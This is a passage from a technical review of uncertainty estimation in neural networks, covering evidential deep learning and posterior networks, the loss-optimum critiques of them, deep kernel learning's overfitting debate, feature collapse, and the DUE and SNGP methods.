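Even with a suitable model, pseudo-counts may be correct only up to a factor. In the video game Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a road, an agent visited the starting position about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts for the two positions were in the right order and grew roughly linearly with the real counts, but they were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between the two positions was also wrong.

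Multiplying every count by a constant factor does little harm in this application. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) for reaching a state, and the researchers chose the 0.05 by trying several values. If every count were four times too low, they could halve the 0.05. A posterior network is more sensitive to such a factor because it adds the evidence to a prior count of fixed size. Using the pseudo-count there would also require updating the flow on every test input to measure how much the density rises, and the result would depend on the size of that update.

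### The optimum of the loss

If the units are fixed, only the loss determines how much evidence the network assigns. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) works out which output minimizes that loss for much of evidential deep learning. In this family of methods, which includes posterior networks, one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its own predicted probabilities.

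Consider a single input x, and let p(y|x) be the true probability of class y there. The average loss at x is

Σ p(y|x) · E[−log π_y] − λH,

where the sum is over the classes, the expectation is over the output Dirichlet distribution q, and H is the entropy of q. Divide this by the entropy weight λ, and write ν for 1/λ. Because the entropy is the average of −log q(π), the result is the average under q of

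log q(π) − log ∏ π_y^(ν·p(y|x)).

Apart from a constant, the product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ν·p(y|x). The loss is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and that Dirichlet, plus a constant. It is smallest when the two are the same, so the best possible output is

a_y = 1 + ν·p(y|x).

The class probabilities add up to one, so the parameters add up to C + ν and the total evidence is ν. The number of training examples does not appear in this result. With the weight of 0.00001 that Charpentier and colleagues used for Posterior Network, ν is 100,000, so a network trained on 40,000 images would ideally give each familiar image more evidence than the whole training set contains.

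In a finite training set, each input usually occurs once, with one label. The optimum for that example is then 1 + ν for the observed class and 1 for every other class, which gives the same total. If λ is 1, the evidence is a single observation. If λ is smaller, the one label in effect counts as ν observations.

A coin makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose that half of the tosses land heads. The table compares the standard deviation of the exact Bayesian posterior for the probability of heads with that of the distribution that minimizes the loss:

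| Tosses | Bayesian posterior | Minimizer, λ = 1 | Minimizer, λ = 0.01 | Minimizer, λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.0016 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.0016 |

The smallest weight gives the right answer after 100,000 tosses, but after ten tosses its standard deviation is nearly 90 times too small.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain why the minimizer does not depend on the number of tosses. Bayesian inference has one prior for the whole dataset, so the data eventually outweigh it. This loss includes the entropy term for every training example, so the influence of the prior grows as fast as that of the data. Bengs et al. suggest that λ could decrease as the dataset grows, but object that somebody outside the learner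 would then control its uncertainty.

Setting λ to 1/N gives exactly the Bayesian posterior for the coin. For a network, N would have to be the number of examples informative about the particular input, which is the quantity the evidence is supposed to estimate.

The entropy weight λ also affects the predicted probabilities, and so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty. In a ten-class problem where one class is certain, the optimal output gives that class a probability of (1 + ν)/(10 + ν), where ν = 1/λ. This is 0.55 for a weight of 0.1, 0.92 for 0.01 and 0.999 for 0.0001. Shen and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty varied with λ, although the label noise was the same.

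### Training on more data

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on samples of different sizes and measuring the average epistemic uncertainty, as mutual information, on held-out images. Accuracy rose with sample size, but the average uncertainty remained almost constant. They found the same pattern on synthetic two-dimensional inputs from three Gaussian clusters. They tested both posterior networks, a prior network and Belief Matching, a method whose network outputs the Dirichlet parameters directly.

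This is strong evidence against the idea that more data reduces the uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that the loss is the cause in every case, because the budget in *Natural Posterior Network* does not include N, which could keep the evidence constant under any loss. In Posterior Network, the evidence can stay constant only if the density at familiar inputs falls as N grows.

They also examined whether densities improve the evidence. Belief Matching has essentially the same loss as the posterior networks, so comparing them shows roughly what the density adds. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a random unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The first number in each cell is based on mutual information and the second on the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs of many kinds of objects.

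| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Belief Matching | Posterior Network | Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 97.5 / 97.0 | 94.4 / 95.5 | 17.8 / 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 87.4 / 87.7 | 86.3 / 86.8 | 26.3 / 54.6 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 71.5 / 68.5 | 75.9 / 79.4 | 56.4 / 64.7 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 71.4 / 70.2 | 64.4 / 72.0 | 43.5 / 49.6 |

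Posterior Network had no consistent advantage over the network without a density. Natural Posterior Network did much worse, and on CIFAR-10 its mutual information was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Ranking the inputs by the entropy of the same Dirichlet distributions gave a different order than ranking them by mutual information.

The densities did help on the synthetic data, where the posterior networks could tell regions with data from regions without, and Belief Matching could not. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those on images to the difficulty of estimating densities with more features, and to encoders that give unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. They trained a Posterior Network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density was low away from the training features, as it should be,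 but the features of the unfamiliar images lay among those of the training images.

Shen and colleagues concluded that evidential networks work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as estimates of uncertainty. They compared these networks with energy-based detectors, which train a classifier so that a total computed from its outputs is large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, detection always improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. This makes sense if the loss only sets a high target for familiar inputs, since a smaller λ means a higher target.

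In another experiment, they replaced the loss with the squared difference between the logarithms of each output parameter and a fixed target, which was 1 + ν for the correct class and 1 for the others. This loss involves no Bayesian inference, but the networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before.

### Why labels cannot reveal the right count

Changing the loss may not avoid the fixed optimum. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no loss for distributions over probabilities seems to give a learner an incentive to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They were looking for an equivalent of proper scoring rules, such as cross-entropy, which are losses for ordinary class probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

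Suppose that a learner's real belief about a coin's probability of heads is the distribution Q, and that it reports a distribution R. Its expected loss is an average over the probabilities of heads, weighted by Q, and then over heads and tails. Because the loss depends only on R and on how the coin lands, this average depends on Q only through the mean probability of heads. Someone who has never tossed the coin and someone who has seen it land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses both have a mean of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss of this kind can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

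Shen and colleagues reply that this result applies only to losses that compare the report with an observed label. A network can learn to match a target distribution constructed in some other way. They trained 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

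This agreement in rate doesn't guarantee agreement in value. For a simple average of N measurements, the variance between random 80% subsets is only a quarter of the variance between independent datasets of size N, because the subsets overlap so much. The corresponding factor for neural networks is unknown, and differences between training runs add variation. The method also requires training 100 classifiers, compared with one for a posterior network.

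Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed a target of this kind as a standard for judging evidential methods. Their reference distribution for an input is the distribution of predictions from ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. Computing it is usually impossible for real data, but they could do so for a synthetic problem with one input variable and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where the true probability of one class rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then falls back.

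They trained 100 ordinary networks on fresh samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and used the spread of their predictions as a reference for the output of evidential networks. Without the entropy term, the evidential networks were almost completely certain at every sample size, and their evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the entropy term weighted at 0.01, the intervals were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Varying the weight from 0 to 0.5 did not significantly change the pattern.

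Jürgens and colleagues describe the entropy term as setting an uncertainty budget. Minimizing the loss with a given λ is equivalent to holding the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples constant while fitting the labels as well as possible. A posterior network would therefore have two budgets. Normalizing the density sets a certainty budget, which is the total evidence over feature space, and λ controls the uncertainty budget. Only the certainty budget is connected to the amount of data. The networks in the experiment output their parameters directly, so they had no certainty budget, and the results do not show how the two budgets would interact.

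The critics have also made mistakes. Bengs and colleagues' 2022 paper set two requirements for a suitable loss. First, the expected uncertainty must never rise as the sample grows, and must fall at some point. Second, the distribution must converge to the true probabilities in the limit. They proved that without an entropy term the minimizer is completely certain after any number of observations. They also claimed that a positive but sufficiently small λ violates the first requirement. Shen and colleagues found that this claim is false as stated, and that its proof takes the entropy of a completely certain distribution to be zero when it is minus infinity. But Shen and colleagues' own result implies that no positive λ leads to convergence to the true probabilities, which supports a stronger version of another claim in the 2022 paper.

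The simulations of Bengs and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with an optimum that stays fixed as the sample grows. They simulated coin tosses with squared error in place of cross-entropy, and measured the entropy of the minimizing distribution in bits, on a scale from 0 to about 10. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the entropy fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 6.4 after 1,000 and 3.2 after 100,000. A loss with one entropy term per example would give the same minimizer at every sample size, apart from random variation in the share of heads. If the loss instead has one entropy term for the whole dataset, the variance is about λ/(2N), which corresponds to an entropy of 6.5 bits after 1,000 tosses and 3.2 after 100,000. The simulated uncertainty declined much as it would in ordinary Bayesian inference. The case that the evidence does not depend on the sample size therefore rests more on the derivation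 and experiments of Shen and colleagues than on these simulations.

### Whether a finite budget can block the optimum

Shen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can output any Dirichlet distribution at any input, and that training reaches the global minimum with unlimited data. A defender of posterior networks can object that their outputs are restricted, because a flow's density has to integrate to one, so the network may be unable to give every familiar input an evidence of 100,000.

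Whether the restriction matters depends on the volume the features occupy. Suppose there are 40,000 examples in ten equal classes, with six features. For the evidence to reach 100,000 everywhere in a class, the class's 4,000 units of evidence must fit in a volume of 0.04. If each class fills a cube evenly, the cube's side is 0.58 and each feature's standard deviation within the class is 0.17. Batch normalization allows classes this compact, because the distances between them can make up the rest of each feature's overall spread.

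With a tenth of the data, the volume has to be a tenth as large, so the standard deviation has to fall from 0.17 to 0.115. The encoder can therefore make up for losing 90% of the data by making its clusters about a third narrower, or only 13% narrower with 16 features. If training can change the volume this easily, the budget does not keep the evidence in proportion to N.

Real flows can't produce perfectly even cubes, and training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Once there is a lot of evidence, adding more lowers the loss very little. In a ten-class problem, raising the evidence for the correct class from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the expected cross-entropy by only 0.009. So a posterior network could end up with much less evidence than ν. But the amount would then depend on the flexibility of the flow, the learning rate and when training stopped, and none of these makes the evidence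 equal to a number of observations.

### Fitting the density separately

Training the encoder as an ordinary classifier, freezing it, and then fitting the flows to the features by maximum likelihood removes this pressure, because the flows are no longer rewarded for high evidence. If the fit is good, N · p(z) estimates the number of training examples per unit of volume, and it doubles when the dataset doubles and the encoder stays fixed. The criticisms of the loss, including the result about scoring rules, no longer apply because the network does not learn its evidence from the Dirichlet loss.

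The evidence still depends on the units of the features. If the classifier has a linear last layer, halving six features and doubling their weights in that layer leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the evidence 64 times as high. To set the scale, the designer needs a neighbourhood volume from another source, such as held-out labels that show over what distance an observation is informative.

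*Natural Posterior Network* fits the flow separately before and after joint training. Shen and colleagues kept both steps, with three passes through the data before joint training and up to a hundred after it. This only partly separates fitting the flow from learning the features, because joint training has already shaped the features by the time of the final fit.

### When only the ranking matters

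Many applications need only a ranking, and Jürgens and colleagues suggest this is probably why evidential methods do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They hypothesize that the scores could be interpreted as density estimates in feature space, but say this needs more research. In a posterior network, the total evidence is such an estimate by design, apart from the effects of joint training on the flow.

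If training reached the optimum of the loss, however, all familiar inputs would have the same total evidence, ν, whether they were in a crowded region or a sparse one. Someone who wants to find the least familiar of a set of ordinary photographs, for example to choose which ones people should label, therefore relies on training stopping short of the optimum. The loss also has no term for inputs outside the training distribution, so the ranking of unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones has to come from the density and the encoder.

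### A Bayesian reinterpretation

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the evidential approach by reinterpreting its counts. They start from tempered Bayesian updating, which raises the likelihood of an observation to a power τ. Observing one label then adds τ, instead of 1, to the Dirichlet parameter of that class. Minimizing the evidential loss approximates this tempered posterior, with τ equal to 1/λ. On this interpretation, an evidence of 100,000 is one label with a weight of 100,000, and the loss is a consistent form of generalized Bayesian inference.

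They call the resulting uncertainty distributional. It is uncertainty about the class probabilities at an input when the network's weights are fixed, which they distinguish from epistemic uncertainty about the weights. When the Dirichlet parameters have a large sum S, the mutual information is about (C − 1)/(2S), and the sum of the variances of the class probabilities also shrinks as 1/S. Vacuity, the prior count divided by S, is therefore roughly proportional to both. Liu and colleagues accept that this uncertainty does not go to zero with unlimited data.

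In their experiments with progressively corrupted images, vacuity rose along with the mutual information and the variance, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble changed differently. The first three agree partly because they are all computed from the same Dirichlet distribution. The difference from the ensemble supports their view that the evidential measure captures something else, but it also means that the measure cannot replace the posterior variance over functions.

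Liu and colleagues also changed the method so that the prior count moves from the number of classes towards a chosen constant as the evidence increases, and τ falls during training as the network accumulates evidence. They interpret the falling τ as control over the effective sample size. However, the schedule sums the average S from each pass through the data, so τ depends on how long the network has trained, and the formula does not include the number of training examples.

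In detection, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the revised method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.6, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method in the comparison and 77.7 for Posterior Network. Liu and colleagues took the other methods' results from the original papers or from published models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Their network outputs its evidence directly and uses neither a density estimate nor a certainty budget, so the improvement does not come from a better estimate of how many training examples lie near the input.

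## Gaussian processes on trained features

A posterior network has to learn how much evidence each input deserves. A Gaussian process does not, because the variance formula gives the answer for any given kernel and noise variance. But the standard kernels compare inputs by straight-line distance, which means little for raw photographs. Deep kernel learning therefore applies a standard kernel to the features of a neural network. If z and z′ are the feature vectors of x and x′, the deep kernel is

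k_deep(x, x′) = k(z, z′),

where k is often the squared-exponential kernel. The posterior variance at x then depends on where z lies among the training features, as feature density does. If the network is frozen, the earlier results for fixed features apply unchanged.

Usually, however, the network's weights are trained as parameters of the kernel, like the length scale but far more numerous. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adjusts the weights, the length scale, the prior variance and the noise variance together to maximize the marginal likelihood.

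### Data fit and complexity

For N training labels, stacked in a vector y, the log marginal likelihood is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (N/2) log 2π.

The data-fit term, −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, is very negative when the labels conflict with the prior, for example when two highly correlated points have very different labels. The complexity penalty, ½ log|K + s²I|, is larger when the function's values are independent under the prior than when they are strongly correlated. For two points with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if the values are independent and 0.04 if their correlation is 0.99.

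A very flexible kernel incurs a large penalty and a very rigid one fits the data badly, so maximizing the sum of the fit and penalty terms should lead to a compromise. This generally works for kernels with a few parameters. "Deep Kernel Learning" (2016) argued that this maximization also calibrates a network's complexity automatically, without needing regularization or a validation set, but Ober and colleagues found cases where it does not.

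### Correlating all the points

Their argument starts from the prior variance σ², which nearly every Gaussian process learns from the data. Write K = σ²R, where R contains the prior correlations, and let r = s²/σ² be the ratio of noise to signal. The data-fit term is then −yᵀ(R + rI)⁻¹y / (2σ²), and the complexity penalty is (N/2) log σ² + ½ log|R + rI|. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

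σ² = yᵀ(R + rI)⁻¹y / N.

With this value, the data-fit term is exactly −N/2 for any kernel and labels, so any difference in marginal likelihood between two fully trained kernels must come from the complexity penalty. Ober and colleagues reasoned that training cannot lower σ² much without harming the fit, so it has to lower |R + rI| instead. It can do this by correlating the training points as much as possible, including points that there is no reason to correlate.

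They tested this on a regression problem with one input and 200 examples. The network had two hidden layers and produced two features, to which they applied a squared-exponential kernel. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly beyond the data, while an ordinary Gaussian process fitted the same data smoothly. A network of the same depth, trained for the same number of steps on squared error alone, overfitted less than the deep kernel. Over five random starts, the data-fit term settled near −100, as the formula predicts for 200 examples, and the complexity penalty accounted for most of the differences in the final marginal likelihood. The trained deep kernel gave a prior correlation between function values close to one across the whole range of inputs, whereas in the ordinary Gaussian process the correlation fell with distance in the usual bell shape.

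The benchmark results were more mixed. The table shows the average log-likelihood (higher is better) of test labels on five regression datasets. "Full batch" means that every training step used all the examples, and "minibatch" means that each used a small random sample.

| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Network, full batch | Deep kernel, full batch | Network, minibatch | Deep kernel, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
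| Boston | −0.33 | −132 | −67.6 | −5.61 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.14 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel did worse than the plain network on three of the five datasets, even though only the deep kernel has a posterior variance that can widen its predictions. On Boston, a small set of house prices, the deep kernel's log-likelihood was 2.72 on the training data and −67.6 on the test data. If the predicted standard deviation were the same for every house, that test score would mean a typical error of about twelve standard deviations.

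Minibatches improved the deep kernel on all five datasets, even though on four of them the minibatch version had a lower marginal likelihood (or a lower value of a bound on it, where the exact likelihood took too much computation). Ober and colleagues concluded that deep kernels succeed because the random noise of minibatch training limits overfitting, not because of a better marginal likelihood.

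Experiments with larger batches supported this conclusion on images. For CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered the test log-likelihood of a pretrained deep kernel from −1.13 to −1.45. Freezing the pretrained network and fitting only the Gaussian process gave −1.14 and −1.07 at the same two batch sizes. On a task of estimating people's ages from photographs, a larger batch raised the bound on the marginal likelihood and reduced the typical error, but lowered the test log-likelihood from −4.7 to −10.4. The stated uncertainty became less accurate, though results varied a lot across the three runs.

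### The 2025 reply

Four of the developers of deep kernel learning objected to the theoretical part of this account. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, accept that the data-fit term ends up at −N/2. But the best σ² depends on the labels and on all the other kernel parameters, and σ² also appears in the complexity penalty. Substituting it there shows what training actually minimizes, apart from constants:

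(N/2) log[ yᵀ(R + rI)⁻¹y / N ] + ½ log|R + rI|.

The expression in square brackets contains the labels, so it is a data-fit term in another form. It grows when the kernel correlates points whose labels differ.

Two training points are enough to check this. Let r be 0.01 and raise the correlation between the points from 0 to 0.99:

| Labels | Change in the term with the labels | Change in the determinant term | Total change |
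|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.68 | −1.62 | −2.30 |
| 1 and −1 | +3.92 | −1.62 | +2.30 |

The higher correlation lowers the determinant term by the same amount in both cases. Training minimizes the total, so it would correlate points with equal labels and keep points with opposite labels apart.

Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. A very long length scale also reduces the determinant of a squared-exponential kernel. If nothing opposed this, ordinary Gaussian processes would fit nearly straight lines to everything, and they do not.

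Their algebra is right, and it shows that the constant data-fit term does not by itself imply that training correlates everything. But it does not rule this out for a network, because a network can move the points in feature space. Suppose a network has a single feature u with the linear kernel σ²uu′, and it has memorized the training labels, so u equals the label at each training point. Every function value is then a multiple of the same unknown weight, so all of them are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated, and the labels fit this pattern exactly. Let r be the ratio of the noise variance to σ². For 200 labels with an average square of 1, the quantity that training minimizes is 0 if the points are uncorrelated. With the memorized feature, it is −528 for r = 1, −985 for r = 0.01 and −1,444 for r = 0.0001, and it falls without limit as r goes to zero, even if the labels are pure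 noise. An ordinary kernel on raw inputs cannot rearrange them this way, so the restored data-fit term restrains it much better.

Ober and colleagues' observation of overfitting would stand even if their explanation were wrong. In their reply, Wilson and colleagues report no new experiments and concede that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with how well a model generalizes. They do say that full-batch training regularly works well in practice, and they list other options, such as freezing a pretrained network. How often the overfitting occurs is still disputed. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) treats it as a known risk and recommends minibatches and extra regularization. A fully Bayesian treatment of the weights also removed the overfitting in the 200-point problem.

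### Feature collapse

Inputs unlike the training data raise a different problem from overfitting. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, then looked at where it mapped a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and one point far from both clusters landed among the features of a class. They call this feature collapse. A Gaussian process that receives only the features gives such a point the same low variance as a training example, and a density fitted to those features gives it the same high density, so both measures wrongly indicate that the input is familiar.

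van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood encourages collapse. If two training points move together in feature space and the noise goes to zero, the determinant goes to zero too, and they conclude that the marginal likelihood grows without limit. This argument holds the prior variance fixed at its optimum, which is the step that the 2025 reply criticizes. As the two-point example shows, merging points pays only if their labels are compatible. But in classification there are thousands of training images with the same label, so the objective still gives the network a reason to discard whatever distinguishes them. It contains no unfamiliar inputs at all. An unfamiliar image that differs from the training images mainly in the discarded details will therefore end up among their features.

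### A feature map that roughly preserves distances

The remedy that van Amersfoort and colleagues propose, called DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), restricts how much the network can distort distances. Ideally, for any two inputs,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way. Mathematicians call a function with both properties bi-Lipschitz.

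DUE uses a network with residual connections, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input instead of replacing it. Spectral normalization rescales the weights during training to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α below one, the correction cannot completely cancel the difference between two inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already used this design in SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They give the constants for a stack of B blocks as L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B.

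These bounds are loose. With α = 0.95 and four blocks, the settings in DUE's small experiments, the network can still shrink a distance by a factor of 160,000 or stretch it by a factor of 14. For CIFAR-10, DUE used a limit of 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the lower bound does not apply at that value. The network also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, so it cannot keep all inputs apart. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the steps that shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz and that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the longer version of the SNGP paper, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call strict preservation of distances impossible and probably undesirable, since a very tight limit pushes the network towards leaving its input unchanged.

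The case for the constraint is mainly empirical. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two existing kinds of deep kernel on CIFAR-10 and measured each model's AUROC, the probability that it assigns higher uncertainty to a random photograph of a house number than to a random CIFAR-10 image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
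| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

GPDNN with the constraint is essentially DUE. Much of the large improvement could have come from the architecture, which changed as well. The unconstrained versions used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained versions used a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet classifier, with neither spectral normalization nor a Gaussian process, scored 0.932 in the same paper.

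An experiment by Liu and colleagues isolates the constraint better. They trained a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process output, with and without spectral normalization, and averaged ten runs. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Without spectral normalization | With spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.976 | 0.990 |
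| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

The constraint helped in every case, but much less than the comparison between architectures suggests. The models in both columns had residual connections, so this experiment measures only the effect of limiting the stretch.

DUE ranked the images by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which also rises when an image is ambiguous. SNGP used the Dempster–Shafer score, which is computed from the class outputs. Neither paper ranked the images by posterior variance, but van Amersfoort and colleagues ranked cases by it in a test on medical data. DUE predicted how much each of about 750 infants would benefit from a treatment and referred the 10% of cases with the highest variance to an expert. The typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared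 with 0.91 when the referrals were random. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14. This is good evidence that DUE's variance ranks cases usefully, but it doesn't show that the variances are the right size, because the ranking would be the same if every variance were ten times too large.

### Variance that vanishes far from the data

SNGP and DUE also differ in how they approximate the Gaussian process, and this determines what their variances do as data accumulate. The exact formula is impractical for large training sets, so SNGP replaces the squared-exponential kernel by D random waves in feature space,

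φᵢ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · z + bᵢ),

where the directions wᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random and remain fixed. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 waves. The product φ(z)ᵀφ(z′) is approximately exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), so Bayesian linear regression on the waves approximates the Gaussian process. For regression with a fixed network, Park and Blei's identity then applies exactly: the posterior variance is proportional to the energy of a Gaussian fitted to the wave values.

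But every wave extends over the whole feature space. Once the data have determined all 1,024 weights, they have determined the function everywhere, including in regions with no examples. Take a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 0.1, and consider a direction in which the training examples hardly vary, with an average squared component of 0.0001. The posterior variance of the weight in that direction is

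1 / (1 + 10 × 0.0001 × N),

which is 0.5 for a thousand examples and 0.001 for a million. An unfamiliar input may lie largely along such directions, and its variance still falls to zero as 1/N.

van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a regression problem with one input and no training data between −3 and 3. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's uncertainty interval in the gap was wide. With 1,000,000 examples, it was indistinguishable from the interval where there were data. DUE's interval in the gap was about the same for both sizes.

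An exact Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel would also keep its variance in the gap. With a squared-exponential kernel, the variance there would in principle vanish too, but much more slowly, because the kernel has infinitely many features, and the data always leave some of them almost undetermined.

DUE keeps its variance for a further reason. It summarizes the training set by m inducing points, which are artificial locations in feature space, and learns a distribution over the function's values there. The posterior variance at z is

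v(z) = k(z, z) − kₘᵀKₘ⁻¹kₘ + kₘᵀKₘ⁻¹SKₘ⁻¹kₘ,

where kₘ lists the prior covariances between z and the inducing points, Kₘ contains the covariances among those points, and S is the remaining uncertainty about the function's values there. Far from all the inducing points, kₘ is close to zero and the variance returns to its prior value, however many examples there are.

If the features, the length scale and the inducing points stay fixed, more data can reduce only S. For a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale and prior variance of 1, an input at distance 1 from one inducing point and far from the others always has a variance of at least 0.632, even if thousands of training examples lie exactly there. DUE used ten inducing points to represent the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, and using a thousand made no significant difference to its accuracy or test log-likelihood. Ten points are enough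 to locate the main clusters, but the variance cannot follow the density within them. As N grows, DUE's variance can therefore stay too large where there are plenty of data, while SNGP's can become too small where there are none.

In classification, SNGP's variance may not shrink as 1/N, because confident examples have little weight, as in Park and Blei's logistic regression. If a network gives each of its 50,000 training images a probability of 0.9999 for the correct class, each image has a weight of about 0.0001 for that class. Together the images add at most 5 to a prior precision of 1, so the variance cannot fall below about one sixth, even at the training images.

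The original paper's method for computing the matrix also matters. During the last pass through the data, Liu and colleagues updated it as a moving average,

new precision = (1 − m) · old precision + m · (sum over the current minibatch),

with a small coefficient m. In the long run, this settles near the sum for one typical minibatch instead of the sum for the whole training set. With 50,000 images and minibatches of 128, that sum is about 390 times smaller, and it doesn't grow if the training set does. Many rankings would survive this, but the variance loses its connection to the number of examples. The 2022 version adds up the contributions of all N examples and keeps the moving average only for endless streams of data. van Amersfoort and colleagues also used the exact sum in their comparison, which is why the variance vanished there.

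Diaz-Bone and colleagues use random waves differently in their reinforcement-learning agents. They build fixed random functions from the waves, and a separate network learns to cancel each function at the inputs the agent has visited. The uncertainty that remains at other inputs depends on how far the function's values at visited inputs determine its values there, and therefore on how the trained network extrapolates.

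### Neural feature maps in 2026

The distance constraint has become a standard precaution. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a deep kernel to predict many related quantities at once, including more than 10,000 outputs of a climate model. The paper cites overfitting and feature collapse as reasons to use residual connections and spectral normalization. Its networks are only about five layers deep and ten units wide, so the normalization adds little computation.

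Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, replaces the standard kernel with the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, each consisting of p features output by the network. This makes the model Bayesian linear regression on trained features, so the compute it needs grows linearly with the number of examples. The feature vectors can optionally be scaled to unit length, which gives every input the same prior variance.

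Stephenson proves that the method is consistent. As the numbers of examples and features grow together, the average squared difference between a function drawn from the posterior and the true function goes to zero, so the average posterior variance does too. The proof assumes that the true function is sufficiently smooth, that the number of features does not grow too fast, and that some network of the right form approaches the true function as data accumulate. The paper leaves open whether training would find that network.

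The theorem gives no explicit rate. Its average is over inputs from the training distribution, so it does not cover the variance at unfamiliar inputs. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, that variance can vanish for the same reason as in SNGP.

On standard regression datasets, the method trained faster than a variational Gaussian process and a nearest-neighbour Gaussian process. Its squared error was lower than the variational method's and often lower than the nearest-neighbour method's. On a dataset of CT scans, its error was about a tenth of the nearest-neighbour method's. Stephenson reports only squared error for regression, because a separate recalibration step adjusts the predicted variances to match the observed errors, after which the choice of model has little effect on calibration. The regression results therefore do not test whether the original posterior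 variances were the right size.

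## What is lost when the feature map is fitted to the same data

Feature density and a deep kernel's posterior variance both treat one trained encoder as given, although many other encoders might have fitted the same labels about as well. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out. Write e for an encoder, D for the training data and f(x) for the unknown function's value at x. Then

Var(f(x) | D) = E[Var(f(x) | e, D)] + Var(E[f(x) | e, D]),

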